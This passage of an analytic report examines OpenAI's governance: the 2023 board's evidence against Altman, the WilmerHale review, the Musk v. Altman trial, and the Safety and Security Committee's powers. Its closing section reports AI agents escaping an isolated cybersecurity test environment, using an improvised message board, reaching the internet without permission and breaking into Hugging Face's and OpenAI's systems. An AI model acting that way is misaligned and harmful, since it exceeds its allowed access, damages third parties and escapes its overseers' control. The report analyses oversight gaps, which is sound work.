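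| Peter Welinder | Named as a witness | To his knowledge, neither he nor any other director spoke to him |
| Bob McGrew | Suggested as someone to talk to | Did not know whether anyone followed this up |
| Nick Ryder | Suggested as someone to talk to | Did not know whether anyone followed this up |

Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever again said it had not occurred to him. He recalled no discussion with the other directors about approaching any of them, though Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo may have done so without telling him. Toner's testimony shows that they talked to Murati directly and that those conversations were a significant factor in their decision. There is no comparable public evidence that they talked to Kwon, Yoon or the rest before the vote.

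Yoon might have been especially useful on the memo's section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", because she had attended some of the meetings it discussed. Retaliation is partly a matter of tone and timing, and Murati was not a neutral judge of whether Altman had retaliated against her. Yoon could at least have said whether she had noticed any retaliation.

In 2025 Sutskever told Eddy he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". When she asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, he said such knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation". Sutskever, who was himself on the board, also called the process that led to the removal "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience in board matters.

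His hindsight should also be discounted somewhat, because he had some reason to be gentle about OpenAI's chief executive. He still had a financial interest in the company, which had grown in value since he left in 2024, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But he did not retract anything of substance, though he had changed his opinion of how much he knew when he wrote the memo. Eddy asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. Ortutay and O'Brien report that at the trial in May 2026 he confirmed that he had written the memo and described Altman in it as a liar.

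### How much one source can prove

Even with 52 pages, the strength of the evidence depends on how many independent sources it comes from. A short calculation shows why, using invented numbers that are not an estimate about Altman or Murati.

Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that an executive lied about something. An informant then hands over screenshots that seem to show the lie. The director needs to ask how likely the informant would be to produce the same screenshots if the executive had not lied. The informant might hold a grudge, might have misunderstood an exchange, or might have sincerely picked the ten worst messages out of a thousand. Let 1 − r be the probability that the informant would produce these screenshots regardless of the truth, so that r roughly measures the informant's reliability.

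Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the file if he lied ÷ probability of the file if he did not)

The numerator is at most 1, and the denominator is at least 1 − r because the informant would produce the file that often anyway. So the file can multiply the odds by at most 1/(1 − r).

If r is 0.8, the limit is 1/0.2, or 5. The odds can rise from 1:4 to at most 5:4, a probability of 56%. If a second informant is just as reliable and makes mistakes independently of the first, that evidence can multiply the odds by up to 5 again, to 25:4, or 86%.

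More screenshots from the first informant cannot do this. Suppose a reliable informant would always have another damaging screenshot if the executive lied, but only half the time if he did not. An unreliable informant would have another whether or not the executive lied. If there is a 20% chance that the informant is unreliable, n screenshots multiply the odds that the executive lied by 1/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ), which stays below 5 however many screenshots there are.

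| Evidence | Multiplier | Probability that the executive lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% |
| 1 screenshot | 1.7 | 29% |
| 2 screenshots | 2.5 | 38% |
| 5 screenshots | 4.4 | 53% |
| 10 screenshots | 5.0 | 55% |
| 100 screenshots | 5.0 | 56% |
| 100 screenshots and a second, independent informant | up to 25 | up to 86% |

A director learns something useful about the executive from the first few screenshots. After about ten, more screenshots add almost nothing, because the only remaining doubt is whether to trust the informant. The director would then learn more by calling someone else than by reading any number of further pages.

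Sutskever was not a second source for the claims that came from Murati, because he had believed her and passed on what she gave him. If she was mistaken, so was he. The directors' own conversations with her did remove the risk that he had garbled her account. Kwon could have been a second source on GPT-4 Turbo. He might have slanted his answer because he worked under Altman, but he would not have repeated Murati's mistakes, if she made any.

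A director could also have looked for reasons to trust Murati more, which would raise r and with it the limit. She had set out her complaints about Altman's management in a document dated September 30, 2022, more than a year before the firing, and had apparently given them to him directly. That was a good reason to trust her, because people who invent grievances to get rid of their boss do not usually take them to the boss first. Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, quotes her complaint that constant panic "generates chaos and churn". In the same document, she asked Altman to stop relying on secondhand accounts of how projects were going and to "go directly to Mira to get information". Sutskever could have followed the same good advice by going directly to Kwon.

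Her 2026 testimony was consistent with these complaints and fairly restrained. When asked whether she thought, by the fall of 2023, that Altman was candid with her, she paused for a long time and said "not always" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other. She now runs a rival AI company, which is a reason to treat her account with some caution.

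### The case for speed and secrecy

The directors started from higher odds than 1 to 4, because they already knew of several things Altman had not told them and of a statement about safety approvals that did not match the paperwork. A director who already thought there was a 50% chance that Altman had misled a colleague could have reached 83%, or odds of 5 to 1, on the same file. Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns materially advanced the board's own, which suggests that she saw the memo as adding to a case the directors had begun to build. Their earlier evidence is probably the best defense of what they did.

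The earlier episodes can justify more initial suspicion of Altman, or they can count as separate items in a "pattern of behavior", the phrase Toner says the directors used, but counting them both ways makes the case look stronger than it is. Directors could also believe that Altman was often misleading without believing every allegation about him. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors saw the memos as proof that he could not be trusted with his role. A board can dismiss a chief executive without proof if it has lost confidence in him. But the memo's screenshots came mostly from one person and fell well short of proving its individual claims.

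Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that the directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do all he could to undermine the board and prevent the vote if he suspected anything. Sutskever had the same fear. Later events suggest they were right about how much support Altman could raise and how fast.

The four directors who wanted to remove Altman also hurried because they had no vote to spare on a six-member board. If he won one of them back, the board would be split three to three. Sutskever was the most likely to waver, because only weeks earlier he had told Altman, at least at one point, that he supported removing Toner from the board. He had thought it strange for an OpenAI director to write an article praising Anthropic, as she had. This history makes him more credible in one respect, since he was plainly not acting as Toner's ally.

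Every witness the directors might have called worked for Altman, and one who was loyal to him or alarmed by the questions could have warned him the same day. Boards usually investigate an executive through a special committee, but Altman and Brockman held two of the board's six seats, so it would have been hard to set one up without their finding out. The directors also had a right to inspect OpenAI's records, but they could not easily have used it discreetly because a staff member would have had to fetch the records.

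These are good reasons for not interviewing half a dozen employees before the vote, but much weaker reasons for making the vote final. The board could have put Altman on leave, secured the company's messages, and had outside lawyers interview everyone the memo named, including Altman. Once the leave began, secrecy would no longer have mattered. Staff might have revolted anyway, and a suspended chief executive can organize supporters about as well as a dismissed one. But the directors would have had to defend only the claim that the allegations needed investigating, and they had enough evidence for that.

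### Five days without the evidence

On November 16, 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI announced the decision the next day without giving an example of Altman's alleged lack of candor. That Sunday, the board said in a second statement that his "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but again gave no example.

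The directors did not show their detailed memo to staff or to Microsoft, which had invested billions. Staff therefore had to weigh the directors' word against Altman's, and most of them knew Altman much better. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that week that the board had not told him of any specific wrongdoing.

The directors did not explain their vote afterward, largely because of where the memo came from. They had kept Murati's role secret before the vote, and Hagey reports that they still did not feel free to reveal that she had given them some of their most detailed evidence. She was now running the company, and they were relying on her to keep it calm. Screenshots of her own exchanges with Altman would have identified her immediately.

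Murati could have lifted that restriction by telling her colleagues what she had told the board, but Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in doing so. In Toner's account, Murati would serve as interim chief only if the board could legitimize its decision. She was waiting to see how events would turn out, and did not realize that her own support would legitimize the decision.

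Murati, by contrast, testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She thought the board had not followed a process that people could trust, and that the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". But in the early hours of Monday, November 20, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. By then they were replacing her with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

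She has consistently described her complaints as "completely management related", which makes her position less contradictory than it may look. An executive can think that her boss misleads people and makes her job harder without wanting the board to fire him on a Friday with no plan for Monday. The directors seem to have taken her evidence as support for firing him. If they asked her before the vote whether she would defend the decision to her staff, she either answered unclearly or later changed her position.

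More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Murati's name came first. The letter criticized "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". Most signers had seen none of the evidence, so the number of signatures shows how little they trusted the board and how much they feared for the company, but it is almost no help in judging whether Altman had lied.

Sutskever had signed the employee letter by Monday morning. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", but within three days nearly all of them did. He testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He also held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares, according to Heath, though he said he was not concerned about losing his equity. Neither explanation involves new information about Altman. The directors who had relied on Sutskever's memo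 no longer had his support or his vote.

On the Wednesday, after the board agreed to Altman's return, Sutskever posted, "There exists no sentence in any language that conveys how happy I am" (Mollman, 2023). The public did not yet know that he had written a 52-page memo arguing for Altman's removal.

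## What a law firm and a court could examine afterwards

The directors who fired Altman agreed to take him back before anyone had independently checked Sutskever's evidence. D'Angelo kept his seat on the new three-person board, alongside Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee a review and interviewed several law firms. On December 8, OpenAI (2023) announced that they had picked Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale.

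### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers had no part in the firing, so they were better placed to judge it than anyone on the old board. However, eDiscovery Today's *Sam Altman May Control* (2026), which draws on The New Yorker's investigation, reports that Altman worked with Nadella to select them. Wang reports that one of Musk's lawyers also said in 2026 that Nadella had been instrumental in choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and described Microsoft's role as an effort to stabilize OpenAI.

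Delaware law does not treat directors as less independent because of who nominated them, and nothing public suggests that either man owed Altman anything. Still, people under investigation do not usually help choose who will oversee the investigation. D'Angelo had the opposite problem, because he had cast one of the four votes under review and sat on the board that would act on the findings.

The review took three months. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and others, and went through more than 30,000 documents. It looked at the firing, the management and governance complaints that had reached the old board, and other issues it came across. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings in about 400 words.

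WilmerHale concluded that the firing resulted from a "breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side, and had not expected to destabilize the company. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

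That last finding leaves open whether Altman's conduct was a good reason to remove him, since very little that a chief executive does will oblige a board to fire him. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement of November 17, the one about candor, accurately recounted the directors' reasons, though those reasons could still have been mistaken. The summary includes no finding on whether Altman told the directors the truth about the GPT-4 enhancements or the Startup Fund, or told Murati the truth about the lawyers.

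The finding on product safety also seems to conflict with McCauley's later testimony that Altman's statement about safety approvals was one reason for the firing. Both can be true if being misled about GPT-4 bothered the directors more than the model's risks did.

Altman had been running OpenAI again since November, so WilmerHale was asking employees about their current boss. "Many" of them cooperated, according to the summary. Anyone with something damaging to report had to trust the lawyers, and the two new directors overseeing them, not to let Altman find out who had said it.

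The committee recommended that the board endorse the rehiring, and Taylor announced that the directors had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI". Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff. These changes were sensible, given that directors had learned about the Startup Fund through a dinner. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, described it all as an attempt "to close the door on a tumultuous chapter".

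### Findings without a report

In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale had produced no written report and had only briefed OpenAI's directors orally. Tech Brew and others repeated the finding. OpenAI's summary is consistent with it, since the summary mentions several briefings to the committee and no document. People following the news in 2024 could have assumed that OpenAI had a full report and was keeping it private. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) stated that the lawyers had "submitted their report".

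WilmerHale's earlier investigations of the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom both led to published reports, which Farrow contrasted with its OpenAI investigation in Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. Enron and WorldCom had gone bankrupt, and creditors and regulators wanted to know why, whereas OpenAI was a growing private company whose staff had just fought to get their chief executive back.

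Some people close to the inquiry also thought its scope was too narrow, according to The New Yorker. The lawyers and the directors responsible for the review have called it independent and thorough, and the committee said in 2024 that it had given WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review. The volume of work, thirty thousand documents in three months, supports the claim that the review was thorough, but it doesn't show which questions the lawyers were trying to answer.

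In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow and Marantz said that they had found no smoking gun, only an accumulation of small episodes. The questions matter because lawyers looking for one grave offense could work honestly and carefully and still set aside most of what had bothered the directors.

A written report could also have helped Altman by listing the accusations the lawyers had tested and rejected. Farrow said that people across the industry repeated lurid claims about Altman's personal life as common knowledge, and that rivals were promoting them, but months of reporting turned up nothing to support them.

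By relying on briefings, the committee protected the company from the risk of a written report being disclosed, but left future directors with very little information. There are reasonable grounds for not writing a report. Witnesses may speak more freely without one, it can leak, and an opponent in a lawsuit can ask a court for it. Musk sued OpenAI that same year. But the committee could have commissioned a report for directors only and argued about privilege later.

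Those directors have a right to inspect OpenAI's records, but there is no written report to inspect. They could ask for the lawyers' notes, but such notes are often incomplete, and the rule that directors share the company's legal privilege is clear only for their own time on the board. Otherwise they have to ask the people who heard the briefings. Summers left the board in November 2025 for unrelated reasons (Bloomberg Law, *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties*, 2025), so Taylor was the only committee member still on the board.

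The wording of findings can also change when people report them orally. In a call with reporters in March 2024, Taylor said the review had concluded that the old board "acted in good faith". That phrase does not appear in the published summary, which states only that the directors acted within their discretion. Toner and McCauley would presumably care about the difference, because a director can act within their discretion and still act out of malice. Without a report, a new director cannot check which phrase WilmerHale used.

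The lack of a written report matters most when directors are looking for patterns of behavior, which were the old directors' stated reason for firing Altman. Suppose an employee now tells a director that Altman has misreported a legal opinion. With a report, the director could check whether WilmerHale interviewed Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo allegation and what he said, then work out whether this was the first such incident or the second. Without one, the director has to rely on Taylor's memory or investigate the earlier allegation again.

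### Musk v. Altman: documents and oaths

The second check on these events came from a lawsuit in which Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit he had funded into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves, with Microsoft's help. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk wanted them to return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit and wanted Altman and Brockman out of their jobs. Although the lawsuit was not about Altman's firing, Musk's lawyers used the firing to argue that Altman was dishonest and that the nonprofit's board had never really controlled the company.

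A court can force people to hand over documents. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to provide documents about the firing, which he considered relevant to the case, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Musk's lawyers had no reason to think they could also get Sutskever's memo about Brockman, because the public knew only that it was "self-deleting". They learned that they could when they questioned Sutskever under oath, MLex reports. Hixson then ordered him to produce it, and the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld the order at the end of October (MLex (2025) quotes her ruling). WilmerHale could have asked Sutskever for the memo, but it had no court order requiring him to produce it.

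The lawsuit brought out evidence that the directors had lacked in 2023. Zilis's 2018 message about keeping information flowing to Musk came from the trial, as did the public version of Murati's account of Altman and the lawyers, which she had been unwilling to give her own staff during the crisis. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said that after the firing the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

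Some of the most useful testimony helped Altman. OpenAI's lawyer established that Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and other people named in his memo. The directors could have asked Sutskever about this in a few minutes in 2023.

Sworn evidence also has weaknesses. These witnesses were recalling events from at least two years earlier, and many had money at stake. Sutskever, for example, estimated that his OpenAI holding was worth about $7 billion. Each side's lawyers also chose which parts of the depositions to show the jury and phrased their questions to help their clients. Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jurors that what lawyers say is not evidence.

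### Altman on the stand

Altman testified on May 12, 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said he did not think he had misled people he did business with, but could not speak for what they thought. Asked if he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." He also agreed that he had heard people call him a liar.

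These answers got a lot of coverage but are very weak evidence, because an honest person and a dishonest one advised by a lawyer would both admit to having lied at some point. People can rarely check answers to questions about someone's general character, but they can check whether Sutskever had spoken to Kwon.

When Molo asked about the firing, Altman said there had clearly been "a breakdown of trust between me and the board", almost the same words WilmerHale had used. But he questioned the directors' explanation that he had not been candid. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," he said, according to the Daily Journal, and he pointed out that they had asked him to come back the next morning.

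That invitation is a fair point against the old board, since directors who are sure they cannot trust a man do not normally invite him back within a day. Fear that the company would collapse could also explain it. Altman's answer seems to conflict with WilmerHale's conclusion that the public statement gave the directors' reasons accurately. His present board relied on that review when it expressed full confidence in him. It would be well worth knowing what he told WilmerHale on the subject.

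Two members of that later board testified for the defense. Taylor, still its chair, testified just before Altman. The board had backed Altman since unanimously endorsing him in March 2024. Part of Taylor's testimony dealt with a takeover bid from a group led by Musk's AI company, xAI, according to DW. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who joined the board in August 2024, said it had "not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety".

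The later directors have watched Altman at work for longer and more recently than Toner or McCauley, so their support deserves some weight. But it is weak evidence of how he dealt with the board that fired him in 2023. Neither Taylor nor Kolter was on that board, and a chief executive who has been fired once for a lack of candor has good reason to be careful with the next board, however he treated the last one.

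### What a nonprofit board should not tolerate

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk on how nonprofit boards normally behave. In his view, choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and the board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. He had never been an expert witness. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 on the case.

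In Molo's version of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, the model skipped its safety review. Schizer said that, on that version, a board could not accept Altman's conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive to fail to give the board complete and reliable information.

Schizer's reasoning is sound, because a board that waits to see whether an unreviewed model does harm has given up on having a review process. But he was applying a standard to Molo's version of the facts, which Murati's testimony partly contradicts. His view is also compatible with WilmerHale's, since a board can refuse to tolerate something without removing anyone, for example by issuing a warning, cutting pay or insisting on seeing the paperwork.

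OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, attacked Schizer on other grounds, saying he knew nothing about AI technology and could not put a value on OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board is responsible for. They argued mostly about money. Schizer thought the nonprofit had given up a great deal in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and its 2025 restructuring without properly evaluating what it got in return. Jackson answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. OpenAI's governance expert, John Coates of Harvard Law School, also testified that the nonprofit had gained from creating the for-profit company.

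### A verdict about dates

In May Gonzalez Rogers said the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The jurors did not have to decide that, because all nine found on May 18 that Musk had sued too late. They had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for less than two hours.

The law allows two to three years to file claims like Musk's, and he filed in 2024. OpenAI's lawyers argued that any charitable trust had ended in September 2020, when he stopped contributing. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case the same day. Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

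The jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that it also did not decide the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff. Altman won the case, but the verdict did not settle whether he misled the directors.

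Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled what Altman told the board about GPT-4, whether he invented the legal department's opinion, or whether the directors were right to fire him. Jurors would have had to decide only whether a charitable trust existed, whether the defendants breached it, and whether they profited unfairly.

### Directors, law firm and court compared

| | The directors in 2023 | WilmerHale | The court |
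|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | A few weeks | Three months | About two years from lawsuit to verdict |
| Power to compel | Could inspect company records, but not force anyone to talk | None of its own; OpenAI could press current staff to cooperate | Could order people to produce documents and testify under oath |
| Access to Altman | Could have questioned him at any time, but did not before the vote | Could interview him, while he ran the company | Lawyers for both sides questioned him under oath |
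| What the public learned | That he was "not consistently candid" | A summary of about 400 words | Days of testimony, with exhibits and depositions |

The court had by far the strongest powers but decided the least about candor, because a court answers only the questions the parties' claims raise. It also came two and a half years too late to help the directors choose. WilmerHale was the best placed of the three to settle the individual allegations, because it had the company's files, access to most of the witnesses and time to phone Kwon. It may well have settled some of the allegations in its briefings to Taylor and Summers.

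A magistrate judge handling copyright lawsuits against OpenAI has ordered the company to hand over deposition transcripts from Musk's case, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions*. A director joining OpenAI's board today can read Sutskever's deposition, which exists because Musk, a competitor, sued, but has no equivalent record from the lawyers OpenAI's directors hired.

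## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee under the attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025, OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company. The foundation held only about 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed, but it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. By autumn 2026, the foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom, including Altman, were also directors of the company.

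OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit with charitable work and no oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it changed the plan after prompting from the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Jennings and Bonta each agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for conditions. Several of these protect the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees model safety and can halt a release.

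### What the committee may see and what it may stop

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lists its conditions in numbered clauses, and Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. The table separates rights to information from powers to act because a committee can have one without the other.

| Type | Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 10 | The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair gets whatever the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security. |
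| Information | 13 | The foundation may have reasonable access to the company's research, models and employees, free of charge. |
| Power | 2 | The foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. |
| Power | 9 | The committee reviews safety practices in developing and releasing models, and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. |
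| Power | 11 | The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release. |
| Report to the attorney general | 9, 11 | OpenAI must hand over the contract that creates the approval right, and give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. |
| Report to the attorney general | 18 | Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. |
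| Report to the attorney general | 19 | The foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its own rights. |

The chair's right to information under clause 10 depends on what executives give the company's directors. If executives tell those directors nothing about a problem, the chair is not entitled to any information about it either. Under clause 10 alone, a committee chair in 2022 would have learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, because executives had not told the directors about it beforehand.

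Clause 13 is much more useful because it covers people as well as documents and lets the foundation's board settle disagreements with the company over what the foundation reasonably needs. In principle, the committee could ask for test logs, a copy of the model and three engineers to examine it, and the company would have to supply them. But the right belongs to the foundation, so in a dispute the committee might need the votes of directors who also serve the company. The clause also can't ensure that employees speak frankly about their boss.

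The committee has strong formal power to halt a release. It can do so even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds, so it does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. Clause 8 also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.

Outsiders can't tell how far these powers reach because OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that gives the committee its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticized the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has also never explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. The memorandum specifically mentions stopping releases, but a model can do damage before release. The committee could presumably order the company to stop an internal test as a safety measure, though this isn't explicit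 in the memorandum.

No clause expressly requires OpenAI to report a safety incident to the attorney general, though the company's promise of "timely information about its operations" could cover one. Like an outside director, Bonta's office depended on the company for information when it signed. The memorandum states that the office was "solely relying" on information and assurances from OpenAI.

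### How a release decision reaches the committee

Before a release, OpenAI's staff test the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee can intervene, as Stokel-Walker describes.

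By the time a recommendation reaches the committee, employees have chosen the tests, run them and summarized the results. A committee that reads the recommendation and approves it has heard a claim, the first of the five steps of checking. It reaches the second step by asking for the underlying results. For independent corroboration, it would need to talk to testers without their managers present, have someone test the model on its behalf, or ask the outside assessors now embedded at OpenAI.

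Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for it delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. He was describing his own committee, but he was under oath, and OpenAI's executives and Musk's lawyers could both have contradicted him with documents. He did not give the dates or reasons for the two formal delays. The informal delays suggest that a director can hold up a launch simply by asking for data, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

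The committee's members are part-time directors, with limited time to read the data they receive. The coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those the coalition could identify were for grantmaking and general operations. At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He answered that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

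That was a fair answer to a question about research, but if the company does all the safety work and the foundation has nobody to examine it, the committee mostly has to judge the work from the company's own description. Clause 13 was supposed to solve this. OpenAI has not published the agreement that puts the clause into effect, so the public can't tell whether the committee has ever asked for staff or had too few.

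According to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs release decisions, since April 2025. That version predates the restructuring and does not reflect the committee's power to stop a release.

### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only foundation directors who are not also directors of the company. Both are observers on the company's board, so they may attend meetings and receive papers but not vote. The memorandum requires this arrangement for the chair but does not give observer rights to any other member, so OpenAI seems to have chosen to give them to Christiano.

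An observer hears directly what executives tell the company's directors and can compare it with what they tell the committee. That would have been valuable in 2023, when the directors discovered contradictions by comparing accounts with each other. An observer can't vote, but this matters less on safety, where the committee has its own powers. In a decision about replacing Altman, Kolter and Christiano would have two of the 11 votes on the foundation's board. That board could remove the company's directors, but it could act on the chief executive only through them.

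Christiano is an AI safety researcher whom OpenAI's old board had considered but not appointed. He joined the board on September 9, 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but warned that these were subjective guesses. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

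He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". This is good advice, and slightly unusual from a new director. Directors have to keep most of what they learn confidential, so outsiders can hardly tell a committee that has checked everything from one that has heard only good news. They could easily mistake the appointment of someone well known for worrying about AI for evidence of competent oversight.

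### The agent incidents of July 2026

The committee's hardest known test came when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped an isolated test environment during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a veto over releases would not have helped.

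OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fairly detailed account of what the company's staff noticed, but much less is public about the committee.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did | What is public about the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
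| June 27 | Responders traced suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required | Nothing |
| July 5–7 | Staff opened a security incident, made repairs and restarted the evaluations | Nothing |
| July 19–20 | Staff investigated an alert, began stopping the evaluations and made the connection to Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | OpenAI was "regularly briefing" it on new controls |
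| July 24 | The review continued | OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the review |
| July 28 | The review continued | OpenAI promised to go over the completed review with it |
| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report | OpenAI named it as part of the governance process that had reviewed the investigation and repairs |

OpenAI's July 21 announcement (2026) is the earliest of these references to the committee. The July 24 statement appears in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and the last reference comes from the technical report, in which OpenAI described the committee's role as "independent Board-level oversight". No public record shows when the committee first heard about the agents, who told it, or what its members asked. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

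Probably nobody had told the Safety and Security Committee about the message board that agents were using. OpenAI says that on July 5 the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen agents using it in May. Executives can't brief directors on something their staff have not told them. If Kolter had asked Altman in June whether every test was properly contained, Altman might have sincerely given him a wrong answer.

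That makes this case different from the 2023 disputes, in which the directors suspected the chief executive of withholding what he knew, and a more honest chief executive would not have solved the problem here. A standing rule that every security incident be reported to the committee might have helped, because someone outside the research organization would then have seen the July 5 event and perhaps the June 27 alert. The directors might well have missed the significance, as the responders did, but they would at least have had a reason to ask who decided to restart the evaluations and on what evidence.

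OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a problem, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. Its August post describing these changes does not mention when the committee must be told about a problem.

It is also unclear whether the committee did more than receive briefings. OpenAI stopped the evaluations, locked away the prototype and paused some training. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. The committee may have demanded or approved some of these steps, or learned of them afterward. OpenAI wrote in July that it was briefing the committee on the controls "and their impact", which sounds more like management reporting its own decisions than carrying out the committee's, but one sentence is weak evidence. The two delays Kolter described in court came before these events.

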